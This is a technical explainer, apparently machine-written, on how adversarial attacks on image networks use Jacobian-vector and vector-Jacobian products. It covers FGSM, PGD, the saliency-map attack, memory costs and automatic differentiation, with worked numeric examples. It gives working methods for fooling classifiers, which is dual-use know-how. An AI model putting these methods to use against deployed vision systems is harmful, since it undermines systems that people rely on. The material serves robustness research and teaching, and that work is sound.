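# Matrix-free Jacobian-vector products in gradient-based adversarial attacks

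## The Jacobian of a network and what an attack needs from it

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network err. For example, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had recognised correctly. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker computes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in each input value, then changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network's Jacobian matrix contains all of these responses, with one entry for every pairing of an output with an input, so it is very large for networks that turn one image into another. Matrix-free methods multiply the Jacobian or its transpose by a vector without storing the matrix entries, and the best-known attacks consist almost entirely of such products.

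### The linear approximation

Write x for the input, a list of n numbers such as pixel intensities, and f(x) for the output, a list of m numbers. In a classifier the outputs are scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score wins. Researchers call these scores logits; a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. The Jacobian J at x is the m-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. A row therefore holds the sensitivities of one output to every input, and a column holds the effects of one input on every output. For a small perturbation d of the input,

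f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Jd.

The entries belong to one particular x. Another image gives another matrix.

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows where the entries come from. It has two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, with these weights:

```
W1 = [  1   1 ]      W2 = [ 1   1    5 ]
     [  2   0 ]           [ 0   2   -3 ]
     [ -1   0 ]
```

At x = (1, 2) the hidden values are W1x = (3, 2, −1). Each hidden unit applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output layer receives (3, 2, 0) and f(x) = (5, 4). Class 1 wins by 1. The third unit is off, and its large output weights of 5 and −3 have no effect at this input. A diagonal matrix D with entries 1, 1, 0 records which units are on, and the Jacobian follows by multiplication:

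```
J = W2 D W1 = [ 1  1  0 ] W1 = [ 3  1 ]
              [ 0  2  0 ]      [ 4  0 ]
```

Raising the first input by 0.1 thus adds 0.3 to the score of class 1 and 0.4 to the score of class 2.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2020), write the Jacobian of a ReLU network of any depth in the same way, as an alternating product of weight matrices and on/off masks. The on/off states together form the network's activation pattern. If x + d has the same pattern as x, the masks are the same and the linear approximation is exact. In the small network, the pattern stays the same wherever the first input and the sum of the two inputs are both positive. Lowering the first input by 1.5, to (−0.5, 2), switches the second unit off and the third on. The linear approximation then gives outputs of (0.5, −2), but the true outputs are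 (4, −1.5).

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in practice, images and their adversarial versions from a one-step attack lie in different linear regions, so the attack does not stay within one pattern. It also reports that the networks are more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. J may still change little at each boundary, because these findings concern only how many boundaries the step crosses. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Roth and colleagues likewise found that their theory, which assumes a single pattern,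 held approximately over a much larger region, so long as J stayed roughly constant. An attacker can therefore get useful guidance from J over a short step, and has good reason to recompute it after each one.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attack as a maximisation. A loss L measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y, and the attacker looks for the perturbation d, within a fixed set of allowed perturbations, that makes L(x + d, y) as large as possible. That set usually limits either the l2 or the l-infinity norm of d. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input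 value, so if pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. Some attackers instead limit the number of input values they change, called the l0 distance, regardless of how much each one changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the l-infinity limit by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the intensity range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

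An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted one must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. In either case, a white-box attacker has the network itself and can differentiate it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and has to estimate gradients from them, use gradients from a different network, or search without gradients. The general definition of white-box access from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also includes the training data, which isn't needed to compute an input gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume the attacker has only the architecture and the trained weights, which are enough to simulate the network and compute J at any input.

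### One gradient step, or many

The simplest white-box attack comes from an observation about linear models. Suppose a score is the weighted sum w·x of n inputs, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εan if their average is a. The gain grows with n even though the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε, so many invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score.

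Goodfellow and colleagues carried this over to neural networks by putting the gradient of the loss in the place of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly optimal. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate of such a model from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A change of that size is plain to see, though people still read the digits without trouble. Against GoogLeNet, a classifier for large photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an image with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding.

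Because a network is only approximately linear, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and looks again after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the allowed set. For an l-infinity limit this means clipping each input to within ε of its original value.
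5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until the loss stops rising.

Under an l2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the limit. The rest of the loop is unchanged. Each round computes one loss gradient, plus some arithmetic on single inputs.

The loss has many local maxima and PGD may stop at a poor one, so a better attack might get more from the same gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starting points per image. The maxima were far apart, with perturbations at angles close to 90 degrees from one another, but their loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attacker who uses only loss gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledge that random starts could miss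 an isolated, much higher maximum, and the experiment covers only two datasets of small images. Still, the results suggest that using only one gradient per step does not badly limit an attacker.

### Rows, directions and single entries

The loss gradient depends on J in a very simple way. A loss is a function of the outputs, so the chain rule splits its input gradient into two factors:

∇L = Jᵀu,

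where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the m outputs. The product Jᵀu is a weighted combination of the rows of J, with the entries of u as weights. Roth and colleagues write the PGD step in exactly this form: the loss determines a direction u among the logits, and Jᵀ carries it back to the input.

In the small network, take the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The softmax turns the scores (5, 4) into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. With class 1 correct, u is (−0.27, 0.27), and the gradient is

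−0.27 · (3, 1) + 0.27 · (4, 0) = 0.27 · (1, −1).

FGSM therefore raises the first input and lowers the second. With ε = 0.6 the new input is (1.6, 1.4) and the scores become (6.2, 6.4), so the network now predicts class 2. The activation pattern has not changed, so the linear prediction is exact, and any ε above 0.5 changes the predicted class.

Changing the loss changes u but not J. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. For their own attacks they chose a loss based on the gap between the highest competing logit and the target's logit. In the small network, with class 2 as the target, lowering that gap gives u = (−1, 1) and the direction (1, −1) again, because two classes have only one gap between them. With a thousand classes, cross-entropy and the logit-gap loss weight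 the rows of J quite differently, but the attacker still needs only one combination of rows per step.

For some networks, no single combination of the rows of J is the obvious choice. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) studies attacks on regression networks, such as those that colour grey-scale photographs or that compress and reconstruct images (autoencoders). These networks have no class boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to move the output as far as possible. The attacker often lacks the correct output and uses the network's own output f(x) in its place. With a squared-error loss, u and the gradient are then both zero at the starting point. The paper describes two solutions. The attacker can start from a random point nearby, where the error is no longer zero, or look for the perturbation d of limited size that makes Jd longest, which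 is the direction that J stretches most. Under an l2 limit, this direction is a singular vector of J, and the attacker can approximate it by multiplying repeatedly by J and Jᵀ. Under an l-infinity limit, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

The input step that changes the scores most may not be the one that does most to change the predicted class. A step of length 1 along the first input of the small network changes the scores by (3, 4), a distance of 5, but reduces class 1's lead by only 1. A step of the same length along (1, −1) moves the scores by just 3.2 but reduces the lead by 1.4. Balda and colleagues point out that, for classifiers in general, the largest output change may push the scores further from the boundary between classes.

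Other attacks depend on individual entries of J. Papernot and colleagues wanted to alter as few pixels as possible, so they had to compare pixels with each other. In a tiny network that they trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, the derivative with respect to the second input has a narrow spike. Moving that input from 0.37 to 0.43 near the spike, with the first held at 1, raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. For image classifiers, they scored each pixel by two sums of entries in its column of J, which measure how much the pixel raises the target class and how much it lowers all the other classes together. Their attack on a digit classifier used this score to choose pairs of pixels to change, recomputing J for each pair. It reached the chosen class in 97% of cases and altered 4% of the pixels on average. Balda and colleagues have a similar need when attacking regression models.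 If the attacker may change only one input, the best choice is the one whose column of J is longest. In the small network, the columns are (3, 4) and (1, 0), with lengths 5 and 1, so the attacker would change the first input.

Products with J and Jᵀ give the entries of J only one column or row at a time. Multiplying J by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column, and multiplying Jᵀ by such a vector returns one row. For a classifier of ten digits, recovering every row takes little computation because it needs only ten products with Jᵀ. An autoencoder's Jacobian has as many rows as columns, so recovering all its entries takes a separate product for every number in the image.

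## How much memory and time the full Jacobian takes

A full Jacobian contains m × n numbers, each taking 4 bytes at the usual 32-bit precision, so storing it takes 4mn bytes. This grows in proportion to the number of pixels in the image if the output size is fixed, and faster if the output grows too.

### Fixed outputs and growing outputs

For a classifier, m is the number of classes, which does not depend on image size, so the size of the Jacobian is linear in n. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The Jacobian of such a network has about 151 million entries and takes 0.6 GB. Doubling the height and width of the images quadruples the size of the Jacobian to 2.4 GB.

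A segmentation network labels every pixel, so its output is as large as the image. Autoencoders and denoisers also produce outputs of this size. With m = n, the Jacobian has n² entries, so doubling the image's height and width multiplies m and n by 4 and the number of entries by 16. A classifier's Jacobian also grows quadratically with n if the attacker targets an early hidden layer instead of the final scores, because the height and width of a convolutional layer's output scale with those of the image.

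The table gives some sizes in 32-bit numbers, with a gigabyte as a billion bytes.

| Network | Outputs m | Inputs n | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 28 × 28 | 10 | 784 | 7,840 | 31 kB |
| ImageNet classifier, 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528 | 151 million | 0.6 GB |
| Segmentation network | 184,320 | 184,320 | 34 billion | 136 GB |
| First pooling layer of VGG-19, one image | 802,816 | 150,528 | 121 billion | 0.48 TB |
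| Autoencoder, 680 × 480, colour | 979,200 | 979,200 | 959 billion | 3.8 TB |
| First pooling layer of VGG-19, 64 images | 51,380,224 | 150,528 | 7.7 trillion | 31 TB |

*On the Matrix-Free Generation of Adversarial Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks* (Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2020) attacks the segmentation network, which marks the cars in street scenes. The photographs have three colour channels, but the attack adds the same perturbation to all three, so n is the number of pixels. If the attacker could change each channel separately, the matrix would have three times as many columns and take up 408 GB. Doubling the height and width of the images would raise the original 136 GB to 2.2 TB.

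Balda and colleagues use the autoencoder to explain why they look for an attack that never stores J. They round n to 900,000 and the number of entries to 8 · 10¹¹, and call storing that many entries intractable in most cases. The largest matrix in the table comes from *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, in which Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) look for one perturbation that works on many images. They stack the Jacobians of 64 images and estimate that the resulting matrix would take up roughly 30 TB.

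Papers are often unclear about whether growth is linear or quadratic, and about whether a method stores J or only uses it. Shibata and colleagues write that other gradient methods for white-box attacks require the explicit Jacobian, and that their own method cuts the memory from O(h²w²) to O(hw), where h and w are the height and width of the image. But FGSM and PGD are also such methods, and they need only the product Jᵀu, which has n numbers. The h²w² figure is also specific to networks with image-sized outputs, since the Jacobian of a classifier with a fixed number of classes already takes only O(hw). The saving is real for an attack that would otherwise store the Jacobian of a segmentation network.

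### Counting the passes

The full Jacobian also takes time to compute. Automatic differentiation software computes products with J and Jᵀ in two modes. Forward mode carries an input direction v through the network and returns Jv, a Jacobian-vector product (JVP). Reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, carries weights u on the outputs back to the input and returns Jᵀu, a vector-Jacobian product (VJP). A product with a unit vector (a single 1 among zeros) gives one column of J in forward mode or one row in reverse mode, so the full matrix takes n forward-mode passes or m reverse-mode passes.

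Whether forward or reverse mode needs fewer passes depends on the shape of the Jacobian. An ImageNet classifier needs 1,000 passes in reverse mode and 150,528 in forward mode. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, so forward mode needs fewer than a fifth as many passes as reverse mode there. Forward mode has an even larger advantage for a generator, a network that turns a short code into an image. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) counts one backward pass per output coordinate for a generator's Jacobian, while forward mode would need only one pass per number in the code.

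When m = n, forward and reverse mode need the same number of passes, which is 184,320 for the segmentation network. If a pass took 10 milliseconds, computing the full Jacobian for a single image would take 31 minutes for the segmentation network and 2.7 hours for the autoencoder. An attack that recomputes J after every step would take this long each time.

An attacker who can't differentiate the network can estimate a column of the Jacobian from outputs alone. With central differences, the attacker runs the network once with one input raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divides the difference between the outputs by the difference between the two input values. In the small network from the previous section, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 gives scores of (5.3, 4.4), and lowering it to 0.9 gives (4.7, 3.6). Dividing the difference, (0.6, 0.8), by 0.2 gives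 (3, 4), the first column of J. Each column takes two evaluations, so the full Jacobian takes 2n, or 368,640 for the segmentation network. One-sided differences reuse the unperturbed output and need n + 1 evaluations, but they are usually less accurate.

### Batching the unit vectors

PyTorch, a deep learning library, has two functions that return the full Jacobian. According to PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more*, `jacrev` computes the rows of J as VJPs with the unit vectors, and `jacfwd` computes the columns as JVPs. Both use `vmap`, which replaces a loop over many vectors with one batched computation. On a layer with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, a plain loop took 1.39 milliseconds and `jacrev` took 0.38.

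The tutorial also times the two functions on long, narrow matrices. With 2,048 outputs and 32 inputs, `jacfwd` took 0.72 milliseconds and `jacrev` took 8.44. With 32 outputs and 2,048 inputs, `jacfwd` took 6.97 milliseconds and `jacrev` took 0.47. In both tests the slower function had 64 times as many unit vectors to process but took only 12 to 15 times as long. Batching therefore reduces the time added by the extra passes, at least for a single small layer. A large network leaves less of the hardware idle, so the time should be closer to proportional to the number of passes.

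Batching takes more memory because every unit vector in the batch needs its own set of intermediate derivatives. If one hidden layer of the segmentation network holds a million numbers, one vector needs 4 MB at that layer, and all 184,320 together need 737 GB, over five times the size of J. The computation can therefore run out of memory even on a machine with room for the finished matrix.

The `chunk_size` option of `jacrev` addresses this problem. According to PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev*, the default processes all rows in one batch, a value of 1 computes them one after the other in a loop, and any other value sets how many rows to compute at a time. SOLVAX's *Memory-bounded Jacobians*, the guide to a similar tool for the JAX library, gives a simple cost model. For q unit vectors in chunks of c,

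memory ≈ M₀ + c · M₁ and time ≈ T₀ + ⌈q/c⌉ · T₁,

where M₀ and T₀ are fixed costs, M₁ is the working memory of one vector, T₁ is the time for one chunk, and the brackets mean rounding up. With chunks of 100, the intermediate derivatives at the million-number layer shrink from 737 GB to 0.4 GB, and the computation runs in 1,844 chunks. When SOLVAX has no memory limit to work with, it sets c to the square root of q, which here means chunks of 430. Its documentation describes this as a heuristic, since the intermediate storage depends on the program and not only on the size of J.

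`jacrev` returns all m × n entries whatever the chunk size, so the segmentation network's Jacobian still takes up 136 GB. A user who needs only a summary of J, such as the length of each column, can write a loop that computes one row at a time, adds the squares of its entries to n running totals and discards the row. This avoids storing J but still takes 184,320 passes.

### When most entries are zero

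The size of the Jacobian has little to do with how complicated the function is. In *How do pytorch deal with the sparse jacobian matrix in jvp/vjp*, a question on PyTorch's forum, a user describes a function that doubles each of 100,000 numbers. Computing its Jacobian failed with a message that PyTorch had tried to allocate 40,000,000,000 bytes, which is 100,000² entries of 4 bytes each. The matrix has 2s on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its nonzero values would fit in 0.4 MB. Setting `chunk_size` to 1 would not have helped, because PyTorch would still have had to return the full 40 GB matrix.

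The same user found that PyTorch's ordinary gradient function handled the doubling without much memory. The VJP of the doubling is u multiplied by 2, so the software needs no matrix, dense or sparse.

If a Jacobian J is known to be diagonal, multiplying it by a vector of ones returns the whole diagonal in one JVP. More generally, one JVP can recover two columns if they never have nonzero entries in the same row. *A condensing approach to multiple shooting neural ordinary differential equation* (2025) uses this to fit a model of a system that changes over time. The Jacobian there has mn columns, where m and n now stand for two dimensions of the fitting problem, and its known pattern of zeros reduces the number of JVPs from mn to a multiple of only one of those dimensions. For the paper's smaller problems, building the matrix and solving with it was much faster than a matrix-free method.

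*SCALAR* (2025) shows how much memory a Jacobian's pattern of zeros can save in a language model. A module of GPT-2 small maps 1,024 text positions with 768 numbers each to an output of the same shape, so its full Jacobian has about 6 · 10¹¹ entries and takes 2.5 TB. If the module treats every number separately, as a ReLU does, only the diagonal is nonzero, and storing it takes 3 MB. A LayerNorm module rescales the numbers at each position together, so its Jacobian consists of 1,024 separate blocks of 768 × 768 entries. These blocks take 2.4 GB, which is still too much to recompute at every training step.

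The figures for VGG-19 also assume a dense format. Its first pooling layer comes after two 3 × 3 convolutions, so each output depends on a patch of at most 6 × 6 pixels, or 108 input values. For one image, at most 87 million of the 121 billion entries can be nonzero, and their values would take 0.35 GB. Deeper layers depend on larger patches, so the saving is smaller. `jacrev` and `jacfwd` don't detect this sparsity and return the zeros too.

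### The saliency map attack

Later papers call the pixel-pair attack by Papernot and colleagues the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It reads individual entries of J to score every possible pair. For pixels p and q and target class t, the score uses two sums:

α = ∂F_t/∂x_p + ∂F_t/∂x_q

β = the same sum of two derivatives, added up over all classes other than t.

Here F_j is the output for class j. A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, so that brightening both pixels raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the others. The attack picks the qualifying pair with the largest −αβ, sets both pixels to full intensity and removes them from the search. It then recomputes J and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

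The attack looks at pairs because few single pixels have both a positive target derivative and a negative sum of derivatives over the other classes. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but a sum of 0.1, so it fails the second condition. Another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Adding the two pixels' values gives α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a score of about 26.6.

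However, the attack has to search many pairs. An image of 784 pixels has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 of them, and an input of 150,528 values has about 11 billion. This quadratic growth in n comes from the search, not from the Jacobian, which has only 7,840 entries for a digit classifier. Papernot and colleagues report that computing the pixel scores from J took the most computation in their implementation, more than computing J. Shibata and colleagues, by contrast, cite JSMA as evidence that constructing the Jacobian is slow.

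The attack needs only two vectors to compute the sums α and β: the row of J for the target class and the sum of all the other rows. One VJP gives the target row, with u equal to 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, and a second gives the sum, with u equal to 0 for the target class and 1 elsewhere. Each step therefore needs only two VJPs, regardless of the number of classes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* nonetheless presents the full matrix as the first step, as does *FastJSMA* (2025), a later attempt to speed up the attack.

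The code in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a library of attacks, expands each of two gradient vectors of length n into an n-by-n table of pair sums, one for α and one for β. For 150,528 inputs, each table would take 91 GB in 32-bit numbers, about 150 times as much memory as the Jacobian of the classifier under attack.

The search over pixel pairs is unnecessary when the attack uses derivatives of the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. Papernot and colleagues use the logits but, as Carlini and Wagner note, switched to the probabilities when attacking networks trained with a particular defence. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target class's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others, and β equals −α for every pair. The score becomes α², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which an attacker can find in one pass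 through a single row of J.

For the version with logits, *Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) shortens the search by requiring one pixel of each pair to be among the k with the strongest target derivatives. In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, where the attack could change up to 15% of the pixels, the original search succeeded on 82.4% of images and took 0.745 seconds per success. The shorter search, with k at 15% of the pixels, succeeded on 81.6% and took 0.473 seconds. The work remains quadratic in n for the values of k they tested, which are fixed percentages of n. At 15%, an image with 150,528 inputs would still have 3.4 billion pairs to score. Norton and Qi describe the work as proportional to kn for a small constant k, which would make it linear in n.

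Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixels took too much computation. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, they estimated that the search would need 2³⁶ operations per step, about 69 billion. The classifier's Jacobian, with 1,000 × 268,203 entries, would have taken only 1.1 GB. Without the search over pairs, the success rate dropped sharply, so they counted the attack as failing on every image.

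Their own attack that changes few pixels needs neither the pairs nor the matrix. It starts with every pixel free to change and finds an adversarial image under the l2 norm. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient. It restores the least useful pixel to its original value, keeps that pixel fixed, and searches again. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes, this attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA with logits. It also succeeded on every ImageNet photograph in the test, changing 410 pixels on average.

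## Multiplying by the Jacobian or its transpose without forming it

A network with L layers is a chain of L functions, so the chain rule gives its Jacobian as a product of one Jacobian per layer:

J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁.

Here J₁ is the Jacobian of the first layer at the input, J₂ is the Jacobian of the second layer at the first layer's output, and so on. One way to compute Jv is to multiply these matrices together and apply the product to v. Another is to apply J₁ to v, then J₂ to the result, and so on through the last layer. Both give the same answer, but the second takes far less computation.

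A network of ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, has ten layer Jacobians of size 1,000 × 1,000. Multiplying two of these matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, so combining all ten takes 9 billion. Applying the ten matrices to a vector in turn takes 10 million, and every intermediate result has only 1,000 numbers.

The transpose reverses the order of the factors:

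Jᵀu = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Lᵀu.

The cheap order now starts at the last layer and works back to the input. These two orders are forward mode and reverse mode.

The order of multiplication that computes the complete Jacobian in the fewest operations may start in the middle. Suppose an autoencoder for 680 × 480 colour images compresses each image into a code of 100 numbers. Its Jacobian is the decoder's Jacobian, which has 100 columns, times the encoder's Jacobian, which has 100 rows. Computing these two factors takes 100 forward-mode passes through the decoder and 100 reverse-mode passes through the encoder. The factors take up 0.8 GB, compared with 3.8 TB for their product. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) points out that finding the order with the fewest operations for an arbitrary function is NP-complete. A single product with a vector doesn't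 require this search, because starting from the vector keeps every intermediate result a vector.

### Forward mode

One way to implement forward mode is with dual numbers. A dual number a + bε holds a value a and a derivative b, and the symbol ε obeys the rule ε² = 0. Multiplying two of them gives

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε,

and the ε part is the product rule of calculus. If a program runs on dual numbers and the ε parts of its inputs are the entries of v, the ε parts of its outputs are the entries of Jv.

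In the small network from the first section, at x = (1, 2), the direction v = (1, 0) gives the inputs 1 + ε and 2. The computation then runs as follows:

```
input        1 + ε      2
after W1     3 + ε      2 + 2ε     -1 - ε
after ReLU   3 + ε      2 + 2ε      0
after W2     5 + 3ε     4 + 4ε
```

The value parts are the same numbers that an ordinary evaluation of the network produces, ending in the scores (5, 4). The ε parts are (1, 2, −1) after the first layer, (1, 2, 0) after the ReLU and (3, 4) at the output. So Jv = (3, 4), which is the first column of J.

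Deep learning libraries apply the same idea to whole layers, with one rule for each kind of layer. In the table, t is the direction received from the previous layer, and g is the vector of weights received from the next layer.

| Layer | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Wa + b | Wt | Wᵀg |
| Convolution | convolve t with the same filters | transposed convolution of g |
| ReLU | set t to zero where the unit is off | set g to zero where the unit is off |
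| tanh | multiply each entry of t by 1 − tanh² | multiply each entry of g by 1 − tanh² |
| Max pooling | keep the entry of t at each winning position | return g to the winning positions, with zeros elsewhere |

The bias b has no effect on either rule because it is a constant. ReLU and tanh have the same rule in both modes because their Jacobians are diagonal, and a diagonal matrix is its own transpose.

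For example, a one-dimensional convolution with the filter (2, −1) turns the inputs a₁, a₂, a₃ into the outputs 2a₁ − a₂ and 2a₂ − a₃. Forward mode applies the same filter to the direction t. Reverse mode turns the weights g₁ and g₂ on the outputs into the weights 2g₁, −g₁ + 2g₂ and −g₂ on the inputs. It multiplies each output weight by the filter entries and adds the results to the weights of the inputs that produced that output.

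Neither rule requires forming the layer's Jacobian, which can be even larger than the whole network's. The second convolution of VGG-19 has only 36,864 filter weights, but it maps 3.2 million numbers to 3.2 million numbers, so its Jacobian would have about 10 trillion entries as a dense matrix.

A JVP takes about twice the arithmetic of one evaluation, since each layer processes two vectors, the values and the direction. It also takes about twice the memory. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, notes that the software can release a value and its derivative as soon as every operation that uses them has finished. Memory use therefore depends on the widest part of the network and hardly on its depth.

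### Reverse mode

Reverse mode has two stages. The first evaluates the network and records what the local derivatives depend on, such as which ReLU units are on. The second starts with the weights u at the output and applies the transposed rules from the last layer back to the first.

For the small network, take u = (1, −1). The evaluation at (1, 2) records that the first two hidden units are on and the third is off. The backward sweep is then:

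```
output weights     ( 1, -1 )
after W2 transposed     ( 1, -1, 8 )
after the ReLU mask     ( 1, -1, 0 )
after W1 transposed     ( -1, 1 )
```

The third hidden unit gets the largest weight, 8, but the unit is off, so the mask sets that weight to zero. The result, Jᵀu = (−1, 1), is the first row of J minus the second.

When a value feeds several later operations, reverse mode adds up the weights that come back from each of them. Ye demonstrates this with the function e^(2x₂) · cos(x₂x₃) / (x₁ + x₂) at the point (0, 1, π). The variable x₂ goes into a sum, a doubling and a product. The backward sweep reaches these three operations with the weights e², −e² and 0, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is

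e² · 1 − e² · 2 + 0 · π = −e².

Residual networks depend on this rule at every skip connection, where a layer's input both passes through the layer and bypasses it.

Computing an input gradient again takes about as much arithmetic as two evaluations, one for the forward pass and one for the products with the transposed weights. Training takes more because it also computes a gradient for every weight, which adds a third product of similar size in each layer. An attacker can skip that product by requesting only the input gradient. Ye gives a higher figure for reverse mode, often 4 to 5 evaluations, but it applies to functions built from arbitrary scalar operations. In most networks, large matrix products account for most of the arithmetic, so two evaluations is the closer estimate.

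Reverse mode's disadvantage is its memory use. It must keep each layer's recorded values until the backward sweep reaches that layer, and deeper networks record more values. But once these values are recorded, a second VJP at the same input with a different u requires only another backward sweep.

### Attack gradients as vector-Jacobian products

Ye describes a VJP as the gradient of the sum of the outputs weighted by u. With u = (1, −1), that sum is the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2, which is class 1's margin over class 2. The vector (−1, 1) from the backward sweep is therefore the gradient of the margin. Raising the first input or lowering the second reduces the margin.

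Changing both inputs by ε in these directions lowers the margin by 2ε. The margin starts at 1, so any FGSM step with ε above 0.5 changes the predicted class. Under an l2 limit, the attacker must move about 0.71 along the gradient itself to change the class.

FGSM and PGD usually use a loss instead of the margin. The attacker adds the loss to the network as one more layer with a single output, and reverse mode starts from 1 at that output. The first backward step turns this 1 into u, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class.

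Each FGSM or PGD step therefore consists of one forward pass, one backward pass and some arithmetic on single inputs. The Jacobian is never stored in memory, whatever the size of the output. If a pass through the segmentation network takes 10 milliseconds in either direction, a 40-step PGD attack takes 0.8 seconds. Computing the full Jacobian at every step, one row per backward pass, would take more than 20 hours and give the same perturbation.

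An attacker can also compute gradients for many images in a single backward sweep by summing their losses and differentiating the sum. Each image's gradient is the same as if it had been processed separately, as long as each loss depends on only one image. According to PyTorch, summing the outputs over a batch can sometimes also give a separate Jacobian for each input under the same condition, though `vmap` is the easiest way. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this condition because it rescales each image using statistics of the whole batch.

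### Checking one product against the other

*You Only Linearize Once* (2022), a paper on the design of automatic differentiation, defines the VJP through an inner product. The vector Jᵀu is the one that satisfies

u · (Jv) = (Jᵀu) · v

for every direction v. This equation gives programmers a cheap test of code for the two products. They draw u and v at random, compute both sides and compare the results, which should agree up to rounding error. In the small network, the left side is (1, −1) · (3, 4) = −1, and the right side is (−1, 1) · (1, 0) = −1.

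Suppose a programmer forgets the ReLU mask in the reverse-mode code. The backward sweep then returns (−9, 1), and the right side becomes −9, which exposes the error. But if the forward-mode code also lacks the mask, the JVP becomes (−2, 7) and the left side is −9 too. The test passes because the two routines still multiply by a matrix and its transpose, even though the matrix is wrong. Separately comparing the JVP with differences between actual outputs catches this kind of error, since the differences give (3, 4).

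### A forward product from reverse mode alone

Gradient attacks and training both use reverse mode, and Balestriero and Baraniuk observe that deep learning software and hardware concentrate on it. Some attacks also need Jv, in particular those that search for the input direction with the largest effect on the output. *A new trick* (2017), a blog post with code for the Theano library, explains how to compute a JVP with two reverse-mode products:

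1. Choose any vector u and compute g = Jᵀu, recording the operations of the backward sweep as well.
2. Take the inner product of g with v. This is v · (Jᵀu), which equals u · (Jv).
3. Differentiate this number with respect to u. Since it is linear in u, its gradient is Jv.

In the small network, leave u as two unknowns, u₁ and u₂. The product with W2 transposed gives (u₁, u₁ + 2u₂, 5u₁ − 3u₂). The mask removes the third entry, and the product with W1 transposed gives

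Jᵀu = (3u₁ + 4u₂, u₁).

The inner product with v = (1, 0) is 3u₁ + 4u₂, and its gradient with respect to u is (3, 4). This gradient doesn't depend on u, so the programmer can set u to any value, including zero.

The second sweep runs backwards through the first, so it moves from the input to the output. It multiplies v by W1, applies the mask and multiplies by W2, which is the same calculation as forward mode. *You Only Linearize Once* instead derives reverse mode from forward mode. It treats the steps that forward mode applies to v as a program that is linear in v, then transposes each step and reverses their order. A library built this way doesn't need a separate reverse-mode rule for every operation.

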